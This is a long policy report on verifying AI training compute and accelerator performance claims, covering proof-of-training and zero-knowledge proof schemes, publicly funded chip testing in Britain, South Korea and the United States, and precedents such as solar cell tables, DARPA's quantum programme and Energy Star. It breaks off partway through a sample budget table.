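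Shavit's paper describes a design with open problems, and nobody has built the complete system. The transcript is the weakest part, because researchers have found ways to forge the evidence in an earlier method that also reruns segments of training, and Shavit's scheme has to resist a developer with more information and more computing power. Many chips already in use lack the security features the design needs.

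### Six approaches to verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares six approaches to verifying AI operations that use thousands of chips for months. It recommends combining several, so that one can catch what another misses.

| Approach | What it could reveal about computing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | What each chip worked on | Owners may have to replace insecure chips |
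| Devices that read the traffic between chips | Whether the traffic fits the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Whether the declared work adds up to the total | Needs a separate trusted computer to repeat some of the work |
| Whistleblower programmes | Hidden runs and false declarations | Depends on how many people know, and on their loyalty |
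| Staff interviews | The same | People may lie successfully |
| Intelligence agencies | The same | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The approaches that rely on people need no new technology and could start soonest. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined country could get around the technical approaches until much more research is done, and many of the devices don't exist yet.

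Power meters are most useful when a developer wants to prove it stayed below a compute limit. Suppose meters show that 10,000 H100s were busy for 30 days. At 40% utilisation, they did about 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the developer's declared jobs add up to 7 × 10²⁴, it has to explain the other 3 × 10²⁴. But if utilisation could be anywhere from 35% to 45%, the total could be from 9.0 × 10²⁴ to 1.15 × 10²⁵, and an undeclared job of 10²⁴ FLOP could go unnoticed. The meters also don't cover a data centre that inspectors don't know about.

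### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a reader check that someone did a calculation correctly, without revealing the data or the model. The prover writes the calculation as a large set of equations and uses a kind of hash to lock in all the intermediate values. The prover then answers random challenges, and would almost certainly fail them if the calculation were wrong. The random matrix check uses the same idea.

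Such proofs are expensive to produce. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, collected the costs that developers of existing systems report:

| System | What it proves | Largest model, parameters | Cost of a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | The model processed a given text correctly | 13 billion | 13 minutes for 2,048 tokens |
| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step was correct | 13 billion | 2 to 4 minutes per step |
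| VeriDP | One step followed declared privacy rules | 11 million | 0.3 to 8.5 seconds per training example |
| zkLLMPoT | The finished model reaches a stated result on an auditor's examples | 13 billion | About 2 minutes for the main operations |

VeriLoRA is the closest of these to a proof of training compute, but it covers only fine-tuning that changes a small add-on and leaves the rest of the model fixed. Even then, proving a training step takes about 1,000 times as long as running it. When Xia and colleagues tested VeriLoRA on a 13-billion-parameter model with 2,048 tokens, the proof of one step took 327 seconds on a GPU with 80 GB of memory and would not have fitted on a 40 GB one. Checking a proof took 14–31% as long as making it, so readers would need powerful hardware too.

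zkLLMPoT requires an amount of computation that doesn't depend on the number of training steps. This makes zkLLMPoT efficient but useless as evidence of how much computing the training took.

If proving V3's pre-training took 1,000 times as much computation as the training itself, the proof would take 2.7 billion GPU-hours, or more than $5 billion at $2 an hour. The cost could be far higher, since Baker and colleagues give an estimate of about 500,000 times for full training. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than ordinary use of a model because training is long and often random, and each step depends on the one before.

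Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that a proof needs to cover only some of the steps. In their design, the developer publishes hashes of the model's structure, its starting values and its training data before the run. During training it publishes hashes of selected intermediate results, while a separate device records the traffic between servers. An auditor then picks steps at random, and the developer proves only those steps.

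Within each step, the proof recalculates only 4,605 randomly chosen entries of each matrix product. If 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing them all is 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰. The random matrix check would take less computation, but this design requires exact equality, and rounding makes A(Bx) differ from Cx.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that proving a run stayed below a compute threshold would cost only $15,000 to $25,000, because there are few ways to hide extra computing. For example, a developer that secretly used twice the declared amount of data would have undeclared data in half of its steps, so seven random checks would catch it 99% of the time. A developer that ran extra steps would produce extra traffic between servers.

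Training would also slow down by an estimated 2–10%, which would add $2–10 million to the cost of a $100 million run. Most of the slowdown comes from forcing the chips to add numbers in the same order every time, so that a repeated step gives exactly the same result. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured this part on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with eight H100s and found a slowdown of 1.6% for texts of 2,048 tokens and 8.2% for texts of 8,192. The rest is an estimate for a model almost 60 times larger, on thousands of GPUs. Splitting each layer across several GPUs, as is common in large runs, would slow training further until someone writes a better program for it.

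They expect a working prototype in about three years and list 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass of training for a whole language model in the chips' own number formats. Nobody has done this, even for a model with a million parameters. The design leaves out mixtures of experts and reinforcement learning, so it would not yet cover DeepSeek's V3 or R1. It also covers only the declared run, so a developer could still do undeclared training in a hidden data centre.

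### Privacy and security objections

| Objection | Proposed reply | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors who repeat the training could steal the data or the model | Repeat it on a jointly trusted computer with no outside connection | Both sides have to trust that computer, and it must be able to reproduce the developer's results |
| Sensors and network devices could leak secrets | Both sides examine the devices and limit what they report | The network devices have to read the traffic itself |
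| An owner can open a chip and forge its signature | Tamper-evident packaging and random inspections | Inspectors need access to the chips |
| The chip maker could build in a secret way around the checks | Open security designs that every party can examine | Someone must confirm that the finished chip matches the design |
| Developers could blame false results on silent hardware errors | Statistical tests that separate random faults from deliberate changes | Nobody has developed reliable tests yet |
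| Governments could use monitoring to control research | Cover only very large operations, and require several parties to approve any penalty | Smaller runs escape the checks |

The replies to privacy concerns are fairly convincing for zero-knowledge proofs. In the design from Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, an auditor learns little more about the model than its number of layers and approximate size. The replies are less convincing for network devices, because a flaw in a device could expose a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

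How serious the security objections are depends on who might cheat. Forging a chip's signature is a lot of work for a research group that wants to exaggerate a speedup, so commercial attestation is probably good enough in that case. A government that owns the chips has more time, money and access. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that today's attestation still falls well short of what is needed against such an opponent, although the gap is narrowing. For international checks that use special hardware, the UN Scientific Advisory Board reports expert estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

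## Publicly funded testing in Britain, South Korea and the United States

Private benchmarks are little help to a start-up whose chip is not yet on sale, and some governments now pay to test such hardware. Britain and South Korea test chips that their own companies design. The United States mostly gives researchers time on unusual chips and lets them do the testing.

Britain has four programmes that either test AI hardware or depend on a test:

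| Programme | What it tests | Who runs it | Public money |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA's benchmarking contract | Current AI models on commercial chips | One contractor | Up to £2 million |
| Scaling Inference Lab | New technologies built into complete racks | CommonAI, a community interest company | £75 million |
| Advance market commitment | New chips for a public supercomputer | The government, as buyer | £146.8 million in contracts |
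| AIRR Foundry | British hardware on real AI workloads | Based at Durham University | £9.8 million |

### ARIA's benchmarking contract

ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, launched its Scaling Compute programme in 2024 to make AI hardware more than 1,000 times cheaper. ARIA's *Scaling Compute* puts the budget at nearly £100 million. The programme started with 12 research projects on new processors, networks and simulation software. Teams must estimate what their hardware would cost to make and run, and justify the estimate to ARIA.

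A claim that a technology is 1,000 times cheaper needs a dated baseline, because the cost of commercial hardware keeps falling. If that cost halved every year, a technology 1,000 times cheaper than 2024 hardware would be only 125 times cheaper than 2027 hardware.

In June 2024 ARIA published a call for a team to keep the baseline up to date, *Scaling Compute TA4 RFP* (2024), and it issued a new call in February 2025. According to *Moving Targets in AI* (Bramhavar, 2025), OpenAI had in the meantime released models that do much more of their computing while they answer, and DeepSeek had shown how far better algorithms could improve training. Bramhavar, who directs the programme, asked the research teams whether ARIA should replace its cost targets with targets for the hardware itself, such as operations per watt. The teams overwhelmingly preferred cost targets, because hardware specifications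 leave out too much of what a technology can do.

ARIA's new call, *Scaling Compute* (2025), offers one team up to £2 million for work from May 2025 to September 2027. The team picks representative state-of-the-art models, applies the known optimisations and measures how they run on commercial accelerators. It then estimates the cost of pre-training, fine-tuning and inference, including networks, cooling and energy. Its quarterly reports alternate between the choice of models and the measured baselines, and about six were due by the end of November 2026. Anyone may reuse the reports and the code under open licences.

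ARIA calls the intended result an "accurate (and open) source of ground truth". That is a fair description of measurements on a few chips, but less so of the figures for large systems. ARIA told applicants not to repeat the full training of large language models because the budget would not cover it. DeepSeek's estimate for V3's final run, $5.6 million, is more than the whole contract. The team therefore has to extrapolate the figures for large systems from smaller tests.

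It is also not entirely clear how much the public gets to see. Bramhavar promised quarterly reports to researchers worldwide. In the call, ARIA asks the contractor to share its findings and code with the wider research community, but also says the quarterly reports go directly to ARIA and the teams it funds. The TEAS benchmark, which covers only inference, may be a product of the contract. EPCC says the Scaling Compute programme funded it but does not mention the contract.

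ARIA has an interest in the result, since a slow commercial baseline would make its own projects look better. It can also end the contract on 90 days' notice without giving a reason. This is an ordinary term in a service contract, but it might put some pressure on a contractor with unwelcome results. The open code is a good safeguard, because NVIDIA or anyone else could rerun the baseline and show whether the team had tuned it badly.

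### The Scaling Inference Lab

ARIA's *Scaling Compute* (2026) explains that an improvement in one component may disappear, or become more valuable, when testers assess the whole rack. Suppose a new processor does 80% of a job 50 times faster and leaves the other 20% unchanged. The whole job then takes 21.6% of its original time, so it runs only about 4.6 times faster.

The Scaling Inference Lab exists to measure such effects. ARIA is providing £50 million for the lab. In June 2026 the government promised at least £20 million more, which it raised to £25 million on 8 December, according to the Cabinet Office's *Over £300 million of investment delivered in six months to reindustrialise Britain* (2026).

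The lab plans to build a new experimental rack every six months. Each is built around one unproven technology, which could be an accelerator, a type of memory or a network. CommonAI's engineers get the rack working well enough for real users to run AI models on it, then compare it with commercial systems. ARIA's *The Scaling Inference Lab* lists four clusters so far:

| Cluster | Partner | What the lab wants to find out |
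|---|---|---|
| 1. Pipeline parallelism | Quettaflop AI | Whether cheap or older GPUs can serve models well if each one handles different layers |
| 2. Heterogeneous orchestration | Callosum | Whether software can divide work among different kinds of accelerators |
| 3. Optical circuit switching | Oriole Networks | Whether a network that switches light signals can remove bottlenecks between chips |
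| 4. Optical computing | Lumai | How a processor that calculates with light performs in a complete system |

The first cluster shows why the lab has to measure cost as well as speed. Suppose an older GPU costs a quarter as much per hour as a new one and produces a third as many tokens. Each token then costs 25% less. The saving disappears if the older GPU uses enough extra electricity, or if users need faster answers than it can give.

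Testing one new technology at a time is sensible, but a comparison with a commercial rack doesn't isolate that technology's effect, because the two racks probably differ in other ways too. To measure the effect of Oriole's network, the lab would also have to run the same rack with an ordinary network. An investor in Oriole would want that extra test, though a buyer choosing between two complete systems wouldn't need it.

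ARIA pays to build and test the systems and expects partners to match its contribution with money or technical work on their own technology. This discourages companies that don't believe in their product. It also means the lab tests only hardware whose makers want it tested, so a sceptical researcher can't send in a rival's chip. A university group may struggle to match the funding.

The lab has published little that an outsider could use to check a claim. IT Brief UK reported that the lab would provide open benchmarks. The Cabinet Office says it is already running real workloads on British hardware, but gives no speed, cost or power figures with that statement. ARIA's descriptions of the lab contain no measurements either. The first racks are recent, so this may change soon.

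The same December announcement includes the AIRR Foundry, a specialist supercomputer at Durham University that British companies will use to demonstrate their hardware to possible customers and investors. A demonstration is weaker evidence than an independent test if the company chooses the workload and the settings, and the government has not said who will choose them.

### The £150 million advance market commitment

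In an advance market commitment, a buyer promises to purchase a product once it meets a stated standard. This helps start-ups raise money, because investors know that a customer is waiting. *New Measures Harnessing AI to Deliver National Renewal* (Narayan, 2025), a minister's letter to a House of Lords committee, announced up to £100 million for chips for public supercomputers. The government would buy the chips once companies reached a high-performance benchmark, which the letter doesn't define. A minister described the plan to Parliament in nearly the same words in March 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *Technology Sovereignty*, 2026).

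In June 2026, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) raised the sum to £150 million in its *UK AI Hardware Plan* and limited it to new chips for inference. The money is part of a £750 million budget for a supercomputer for the AI Research Resource (AIRR), which gives British researchers, small companies and public bodies free computing. Another £250 million will buy more specialised hardware later, and the remaining £350 million will pay for established vendors' hardware and the data centre.

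DSIT planned to award the £150 million in the summer of 2026, but the award came in December. In *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support* (2026), the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade announced contracts worth £146.8 million with three British companies, Fractile, OLIX and Lumai.

The main announcements include neither a performance figure that the chips must reach nor the name of an independent judge, though the government may have published these elsewhere. DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026), a notice to organisations that might host the supercomputer, says only that DSIT would make the award, so the buyer probably judged the bids itself or chose the people who did.

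DSIT expects the first phase of the supercomputer, including these chips, to start work in early 2028, more than a year after the award. The announcement calls the scheme a commitment to buy hardware early, but does not make clear whether companies had to meet the standard before winning a contract or only have to meet it before they are paid. The risks for taxpayers are very different in the two cases. If companies had to meet the standard to win a contract, somebody has already measured their hardware, and the government could publish the results. Otherwise, the important test is still to come.

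A throughput target alone would not be enough, because a company could meet it by using large batches that slow each user's answers. The standard would also have to specify the model, precision, accuracy, speed for each user and power. DSIT may well have specified all of these in the tender documents, but readers can't tell from the public announcements.

It was also unclear from the start how far the government meant to favour British companies. The UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* described the £150 million as a commitment to buy from "innovative startups and British firms". RCR Wireless News' *UK pumps money into sovereign AI* (2026) noted that these groups could be separate or overlap. In a written answer on 8 June, reproduced by UK Parliament (2026), the government said it bases procurement decisions on value for money, security and performance, not on the supplier's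 nationality. Six months later the Cabinet Office listed the three contracts under the heading "Buying British". The written answer and the heading can be consistent if the British chips were the best on offer, but an outsider would need the losing bids' scores to check whether they were.

### South Korea's K-Perf

In South Korea, a council of 15 organisations launched K-Perf, a shared set of performance measures for Korean NPUs, in December 2025. Its members include three chip makers, FuriosaAI, Rebellions and HyperAccel, and possible customers such as Naver Cloud, KT Cloud and Kakao Enterprise (Asia Business Daily, 2025). The customers proposed use cases for the chips, and the council set models, test conditions and measures to match.

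K-Perf is a better basis for a purchase than a peak rate. A cloud company that runs a customer-service chatbot cares about how many conversations a chip can handle at an acceptable speed, and K-Perf can measure that directly. Buyers also help choose the workload, which makes it harder for a chip maker to pick one that favors its chip.

The first results came in June 2026. Digital Today reports that the Ministry of Science and ICT tested two chips, FuriosaAI's Renegade and Rebellions' Rebel-100, with the Telecommunications Technology Association and a government institute that plans and evaluates technology research. The tests varied model size, input and output length, and the number of simultaneous users. Both chips met customers' performance requirements.

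Digital Today gives no throughput, latency, power or price figures for this verdict, and no pass mark. A buyer who wants them would have to look for a fuller report or ask the ministry. A pass alone is little help in choosing a chip. If a customer needs 30 tokens per second for each of 20 users, a chip that delivers 31 per user passes, and so does one that delivers 90. The verdict also doesn't show how either tested chip compares with NVIDIA's, which most buyers would otherwise use.

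A pass can still be useful to a cautious buyer because it suggests that the chip and its software work across a range of ordinary conditions. AMD's MI300X had real problems with this in 2024, despite its high peak rate. But the buyer still bears all the risk that their own workload will run badly on it, in which case they have to accept the poor performance or replace the chip.

The ministry plans to extend K-Perf to chips inside devices such as robots and cameras, and to build a testbed around it. It also openly promotes the Korean AI chip industry. In 2025 it spent more than 250 billion won on research, trials and commercialisation of Korean AI chips, and supported 26 products from 16 companies. At K-Perf's launch event, the deputy prime minister, who also heads the ministry, gave commendations to the technology chiefs of Rebellions and FuriosaAI. Six months later the ministry reported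 that both companies' chips had passed.

Nothing suggests that the ministry changed a result. The chips may simply be good, and the customers on the council have a reason to object to a standard that is too easy. But publishing the throughput and latency at each setting would cost almost nothing after the tests were finished, and would let readers judge for themselves. The chip makers might object that the figures would help competitors, though that is a weak reason for secrecy once the chips are on sale, because any customer could measure the same things.

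### American testbeds, public computing and NIST

The Department of Energy's Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, opened a testbed of unusual AI accelerators to outside researchers in 2022. It began with machines from Cerebras and SambaNova and later added systems from Graphcore and Groq. Researchers apply for time, run their own programs and publish what they find. Argonne's staff have also published comparisons of how language models run on several of these machines and on ordinary GPUs.

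A testbed of this kind removes the most basic obstacle to checking a chip, which is lack of access to the hardware, though it doesn't produce a verdict on each chip. A doctoral student who doubts a published speedup on a Cerebras machine could apply to run the code at Argonne. The student would need only the laboratory's approval, whereas in Britain's Scaling Inference Lab the company whose technology is in the rack is a partner in the test. The student would still depend on the vendor's software and on whichever generation of the hardware Argonne has, so checking a claim about the newest chip may have to wait.

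The National Science Foundation, together with other federal agencies and private companies, began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024. It gives researchers and teachers computing time on public and commercial machines. Such programmes exist mainly to support new research, so a proposal to repeat somebody else's measurement competes with proposals that could lead to a discovery. The available chips and the federal budget change from year to year, so anyone planning a rerun should check which machines are still open.

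NIST measures AI models more than chips. In September 2025, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared DeepSeek's models with American ones, including the cost of using them. It found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. This helps customers, but it is weak evidence about hardware, because token prices include the seller's profit or loss and can change even when the chips run at the same speed.

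The comparison also raised a conflict-of-interest problem, because the US government was judging a contest it wanted American companies to win. NIST is part of the Department of Commerce, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the result as proof that American AI dominates. NIST published the details of its tests, so readers could assess the findings separately from his statement.

### Testing chips that the government promotes

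The British state has several different ties to the companies whose hardware it tests. Its Sovereign AI fund invested in OLIX in August, as the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips* (2026) announced, and in Fractile in November, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026). Both companies won purchase contracts within months. The table combines the announcements about five companies:

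| Company | State investment | Partner in the lab | Purchase contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractile | Yes | No | Yes |
| OLIX | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lumai | None named | Yes | Yes |
| Callosum | Yes | Yes | No |
| Oriole Networks | None named | Yes | No |

DSIT intended these links, and its hardware plan describes a path from research to testing, then to public purchase and private investment. The Sovereign AI fund is supposed to work with the Scaling Inference Lab to validate new technologies and prepare them for public supercomputers. The lab is also supposed to show British hardware to large AI companies. A bad test result would therefore hurt the state as an investor, embarrass it as a buyer and spoil the demonstration to those companies.

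Lumai is the clearest example. ARIA's page about the lab carries a headline that Lumai's technology cuts data-centre power consumption by 90% and makes processing 50 times faster. The page gives no baseline for either figure and no measurement by the lab. ARIA described only the first three clusters in September, so Lumai's cluster may be too new to have produced results. The figures are promotional claims about a partner's product, but readers could easily mistake them for the lab's findings because they appear on its page. DSIT also featured Lumai in its hardware plan and stated as fact that the company's approach is improving performance and energy efficiency.

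Without a baseline, Lumai's two figures are hard to interpret. A system that used a tenth of the power and finished the same work 50 times faster would use 500 times less energy per task. That is an extraordinary claim, and Lumai may not intend the figures to be combined. The 50-fold figure might also apply only to matrix multiplication. For a single user, speed depends mainly on memory bandwidth, so arithmetic 50 times faster would make no noticeable difference unless the memory became faster too. The gain could be substantial with large batches or long prompts.

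The power claim has similar limits. Suppose accelerators use 60% of a data centre's electricity, and CPUs, networks and cooling use the rest. Accelerators that needed no power at all would save that 60%, plus part of the cooling. To reach a 90% saving, the new system would also have to do the same work with fewer servers. The lab is well placed to test the claim because it builds complete racks and could measure the power they draw at the plug.

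ARIA's independence has also been questioned because its chair, Matt Clifford, accepted a senior role at Anthropic while remaining at ARIA. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called this a "clear conflict of interest" in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to the AI minister. She asked how the government would stop commercially valuable information from reaching the company. Anthropic uses enormous numbers of chips, so it could benefit from knowing early which new ones work. The letter doesn't mention the lab or suggest that anyone has interfered with a test.

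The tests still have some value despite these conflicts. A government that buys chips has its own reason to test them honestly, since its researchers will have to use a slow computer if it chooses badly. MLPerf and SemiAnalysis also have ties to the industry, but the British lab and K-Perf have so far given readers much less to check.

The lab can still correct this. Bramhavar's term at ARIA is ending, and the lab is recruiting a director who will settle its governance and long-term funding. From 2028, researchers will also be able to time their own programs on the British supercomputer's Fractile, OLIX and Lumai hardware and compare the results with other machines, if the terms of use let them publish. But by then the government will have spent much of the money.

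## How to design a publicly funded verification programme

A government that funds verification has to decide which claims to test, what kind of work to pay for, who does the testing, where the hardware comes from, whether to publish failures and how often to retest. Similar choices arose in earlier programmes for solar cells, quantum computers and household appliances. The solar programme has run for more than thirty years, the quantum programme is only now reaching its main tests, and the appliance programme failed badly before officials fixed it.

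### Certified records for solar cells

A solar cell's efficiency is the share of sunlight's energy it turns into electricity. Manufacturers and university groups compete for efficiency records, so they have much the same reasons as chip makers to choose a flattering figure. Since 1993 an international group of scientists has published tables of the best confirmed results twice a year. *Solar Cell Efficiency Tables (Version 66)* (Green, Dunlop and colleagues, 2025) includes a result only if a recognised test centre has measured it independently.

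The test centre measures the cell at 25 °C under light of a standard spectrum and strength, 1,000 watts per square metre. The rules also define the cell's area, because dividing the same power by a smaller area gives a higher efficiency. Results for the "active area" alone don't qualify. (Chip makers gain a similar advantage when they divide throughput by the accelerators' power and leave out cooling and networks.)

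Minimum sizes also apply, because small devices are easier to make well. According to pv magazine's *All solar cell efficiencies at a glance* (2026), a 0.05 cm² cell made from perovskite, a newer material, reached 28.0% efficiency in the June 2026 tables, while a 0.72 m² perovskite module reached only 19.3%. Someone who saw only the first figure would greatly overestimate the efficiency of a full-size panel, just as someone who saw only a fast kernel's results could overestimate the performance of a whole rack.

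Each result has a margin of error. Version 66 lists a silicon cell from the Chinese manufacturer Longi at 27.8%, plus or minus 0.4 percentage points. The next two versions added Longi cells at 27.9% and 28.1%. Each increase is smaller than the margin of error, so the certificates are better evidence that silicon cells have reached about 28% than that each cell beat the previous one.

Independent laboratories can still disagree if they use different methods. *How reliable are efficiency measurements of perovskite solar cells* describes a comparison of ten laboratories, two of them accredited for such measurements. Their results varied almost ten times as much for a slow-responding perovskite cell as for an ordinary silicon one, mainly because of differences in method rather than equipment.

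A neutral laboratory can measure an accelerator under fixed conditions, as it can a solar cell. But a laboratory can receive a solar cell by post and test it without the maker's help, while a new accelerator may need a special rack, unfinished software and the maker's engineers. AI models and the software that runs them also change from year to year, unlike sunlight.

### DARPA's Quantum Benchmarking Initiative

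DARPA, the US defence research agency, started its Quantum Benchmarking Initiative in mid-2024 to find out whether anyone can build a "utility-scale" quantum computer by 2033, meaning one whose computing is worth more than it costs. Quantum computers use the physics of very small systems and could solve some problems much faster than ordinary computers.

DARPA's *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative Topic (QBIT)* (2026) describes three stages. The table adds the payment limits and the number of active companies that DARPA lists on its website.

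| Stage | Usual length | What the evaluators examine | Maximum payment per company | Companies on 8 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 months | Whether the concept is plausible | $1 million | 2 |
| B | 12 months | The development plan and its risks | $15 million | 7 |
| C | 36 months | Components, prototypes and the final design | $300 million | 6 |

DARPA pays when a company reaches a milestone. In Stage A, for example, it pays up to $150,000 for the opening meeting, $500,000 for a design review and $350,000 for the final report. Stage C payments in any year can't exceed half of what the company spends on developing its machine that year. To collect $300 million in three years, a company would therefore have to spend an average of at least $200 million a year.

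The stages limit how much money is spent on weak proposals. Taking 20 companies through Stage A costs at most $20 million, which is 7% of the limit for a single company in Stage C. A programme for AI hardware could work the same way, first checking arithmetic and documents, then running a test over a remote connection, and only then examining a complete rack.

In October 2026 DARPA moved Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM and IonQ into Stage C, joining Microsoft and PsiQuantum. The programme's director called this the point "where we begin moving from plans to proof" (Stanciuc, 2026, *DARPA picks 4 more teams to prove a useful quantum computer*), so the main tests are still to come. But an IBM director said the promotion "validates the strength of IBM's path" (Edwards, 2026, *DARPA Adds 4 Companies to QBI's Final Stage*). Companies will advertise each stage they pass, so a public tester should state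 plainly what it has and hasn't measured.

The quantum programme is a good model for dealing with secretive companies that own scarce hardware, but a poorer one for routine speed tests. DARPA has to judge machines that don't exist yet, whereas testers can already time most accelerators. The $300 million is also much more than a test would cost, since it helps pay for the company's own research. And DARPA expects applicants to propose how to calculate the value of their machine's computing, but a seller of AI chips shouldn't have that much influence over the measure.

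### Energy Star's fake products

Energy Star is a US government label for energy-efficient products. In 2009 and 2010 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, tested it by inventing four companies and 20 products. GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) reports that 15 products won the label, two failed, and three received no answer before the investigation ended.

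One of the approved products was a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. GAO had submitted it through an automatic system, and officials admitted that probably nobody had read the description. A computer monitor received approval within 30 minutes. When GAO claimed that a dehumidifier was 20% more efficient than any on the official list, an official asked whether the figure was right and accepted an email saying it was.

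Only four of the 20 products needed confirmation from an independent body:

| | Label granted | Rejected | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent confirmation required | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Not required | 14 | 0 | 2 |

Officials rejected a fan and a light bulb because the required independent confirmation was missing. They again accepted GAO's word for the third product, an air cleaner pictured as a feather duster stuck to a space heater, even though GAO had left the space for the required laboratory file number blank. Requiring an independent check is useful only if someone contacts the laboratory.

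GAO didn't examine the checks made after products went on sale, so its results don't show how many real products broke the rules. Competitors did catch some. Their complaints led to an agreement with LG over how to test its refrigerators, and the Department of Energy later ordered LG to remove the label from some of them.

The agencies had begun planning independent tests before GAO published its report. They then promised more testing, and the Department of Energy sent subpoenas to three lamp sellers, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Uncovering Flaws in the Energy Star Program*. Wendt's *Energy Star Beefs Up Requirements and Enforcement* also describes changes to the standards and certification. Since 2011, each product has needed testing by a recognised laboratory and certification by an independent body before it can carry the label. The certifiers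 also retest a sample of products each year.

A government list of approved AI chips could fail as Energy Star did if officials copied the makers' figures into a database. Inspectors can buy a refrigerator in a shop without telling the manufacturer, and they can rent a GPU from a cloud company in the same way, but they can't get a prototype like this. Energy Star also covers tens of thousands of models, while there are few enough AI accelerators for a small team to test most of those it can get.

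### Which claims to test

A public programme should choose important claims that nobody else tests and that a test could settle. Popular chips already have several private benchmarks. Claims about in-house chips matter a great deal, but a tester without access to the chips can do little to check them. Declarations of training compute also matter, but a regulator with legal powers is better placed to check those.

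That leaves two good candidates. The first is new hardware that the government is about to buy, because a wrong figure would cost taxpayers money and the seller has a strong reason to cooperate. The second is speedups reported in research papers, because they are cheap to test and hardly anyone tries to reproduce them.

The programme should choose which papers to check at random. If authors could volunteer, the careful ones would come forward, and if critics nominated papers, the sample would contain too many bad ones. If the team reran 100 randomly chosen speedup claims and 30 failed, the true failure rate in the field would probably be between about 21% and 40%, which is precise enough for reviewers to judge how sceptical to be. Random selection also means that any author might face a check.

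### What to fund

| Option | In its favour | Main weakness | A guide to the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement team | Gives comparable results and builds up skills | Can test only a limited number of claims | £2 million for ARIA's contract |
| Testbed | Lets sceptics use rare hardware | Machines age, and nobody has to reach a verdict | £75 million for Britain's Scaling Inference Lab |
| Computer time for reruns | Many researchers can take part | Works only for hardware that someone rents out | $16 an hour for eight GPUs at $2 each |
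| Reference methods | Private testers can use them too | Somebody still has to run the tests | A few salaries |
| Research on remote verification | Might reach hardware that outsiders can't use | Might fail, or chip makers might not adopt it | About $30 million for one proposal |

A government with little money should start with a measurement team and give it some computer time to hand out to other researchers. Computer time alone would probably achieve less, because academics gain little from repeating someone else's work. The programme could pay them a fee and publish their reruns under their names.

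The perovskite comparison is a good reason to fund reference methods early, although they are easy to neglect. Before ranking chips, a team could ask five laboratories to test the same accelerator on the same model. If their results differ by 15%, the method isn't yet precise enough to check a claimed speedup of 10%.

Testbeds are worth their much higher cost when researchers also need the hardware for other work. Research on remote verification is a long-term investment, so a government shouldn't count on it for a purchase next year.

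### Who runs the tests and where the hardware comes from

A government laboratory can keep its staff for decades and protect company secrets, but it is slow to hire. Universities and private testers can start sooner, though many of them receive money or hardware from chip makers. The solar cell efficiency tables use several test centres in different countries, so no single centre controls the results. Using several centres is probably best once there are agreed methods, but one team is simpler until then.

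The programme needs a rule on conflicts of interest for its testers. DARPA warns that an organisation that helps it evaluate quantum computers may be unable to enter its programme as a developer, and may have to declare its role when bidding for other government quantum computing work. A programme for AI hardware could bar testers from owning shares in chip makers, and from working for a company within a year of testing its product.

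The solar tables also handle unavoidable exceptions simply. Some cells come from the test centres themselves, and a footnote marks results that no outside laboratory measured, so readers can decide how much to trust them.

The tester can borrow, buy or rent the hardware:

- A loan is free and may be the only way to test a chip before its release. But the maker can pick its best unit, set conditions on publication or ask for the chip back.
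- Buying gives the tester control, and an anonymous purchase prevents the maker from choosing the unit. The hardware soon becomes outdated.
- Renting suits short tests and needs no permission from the maker. The tester can also rent from two cloud companies and see whether the results agree.

Renting is usually much cheaper than buying for chips that cloud companies offer. If an eight-GPU server costs $300,000 and rental costs $2 per GPU-hour, the purchase price would cover 18,750 hours on eight rented GPUs, or just over two years of continuous use. A team that needs the server one day in five could rent for more than ten years with the same money, and could move to newer chips at any time. The tester should read the contract first, since some software licences forbid users to publish benchmark results without permission.

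### Publishing failures and renewing tests

If a company can hide bad results, it can repeat a test until it gets a good one. If repeated runs have a standard deviation of 3%, the best of ten will be about 4.6% above the average, even though the chip hasn't improved.

None of the three precedents solves this problem. The solar tables list only the highest results, so a cell that misses its claimed record doesn't appear. In its *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative (QBI) 2026 Announcement* (2025), DARPA promises to tell US agencies if a design passes, but doesn't promise to tell the public if one fails. DARPA has evaluated more than 20 organisations and lists 15 as active. It also removes companies from the list while they wait for a contract for the next stage, so a company's absence could mean that it failed, withdrew or is awaiting a contract.

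Companies have a fair reason to keep results private before a product launch. The programme could announce each test when it begins, then publish the result when the chip goes on sale or after a year, whichever comes first. The company would have two weeks to point out mistakes, and the programme would print the company's reply beside the result. Some companies would refuse these terms, but the tests that took place would be far more informative.

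How long a result stays useful depends on the technology. Version 66 of the solar tables still lists a gallium arsenide cell measured in 2018, but an accelerator's result can be out of date in two months if new software doubles the chip's speed. Each result should therefore expire, perhaps after six months. The maker could request an earlier retest at its own expense.

The test also has to change as new models appear. To keep results comparable, the team can run the old and new tests on the same few chips for one round. If two chips both score 100 on the old test but score 40 and 70 on the new one, readers learn that the old test hid a large difference between them.

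### A £2 million budget

The following budget for a two-year measurement team uses assumed salaries and an exchange rate of $1.30 to the pound:

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Five engineers | £120,000 a year each, including overheads | £1,200,000 |
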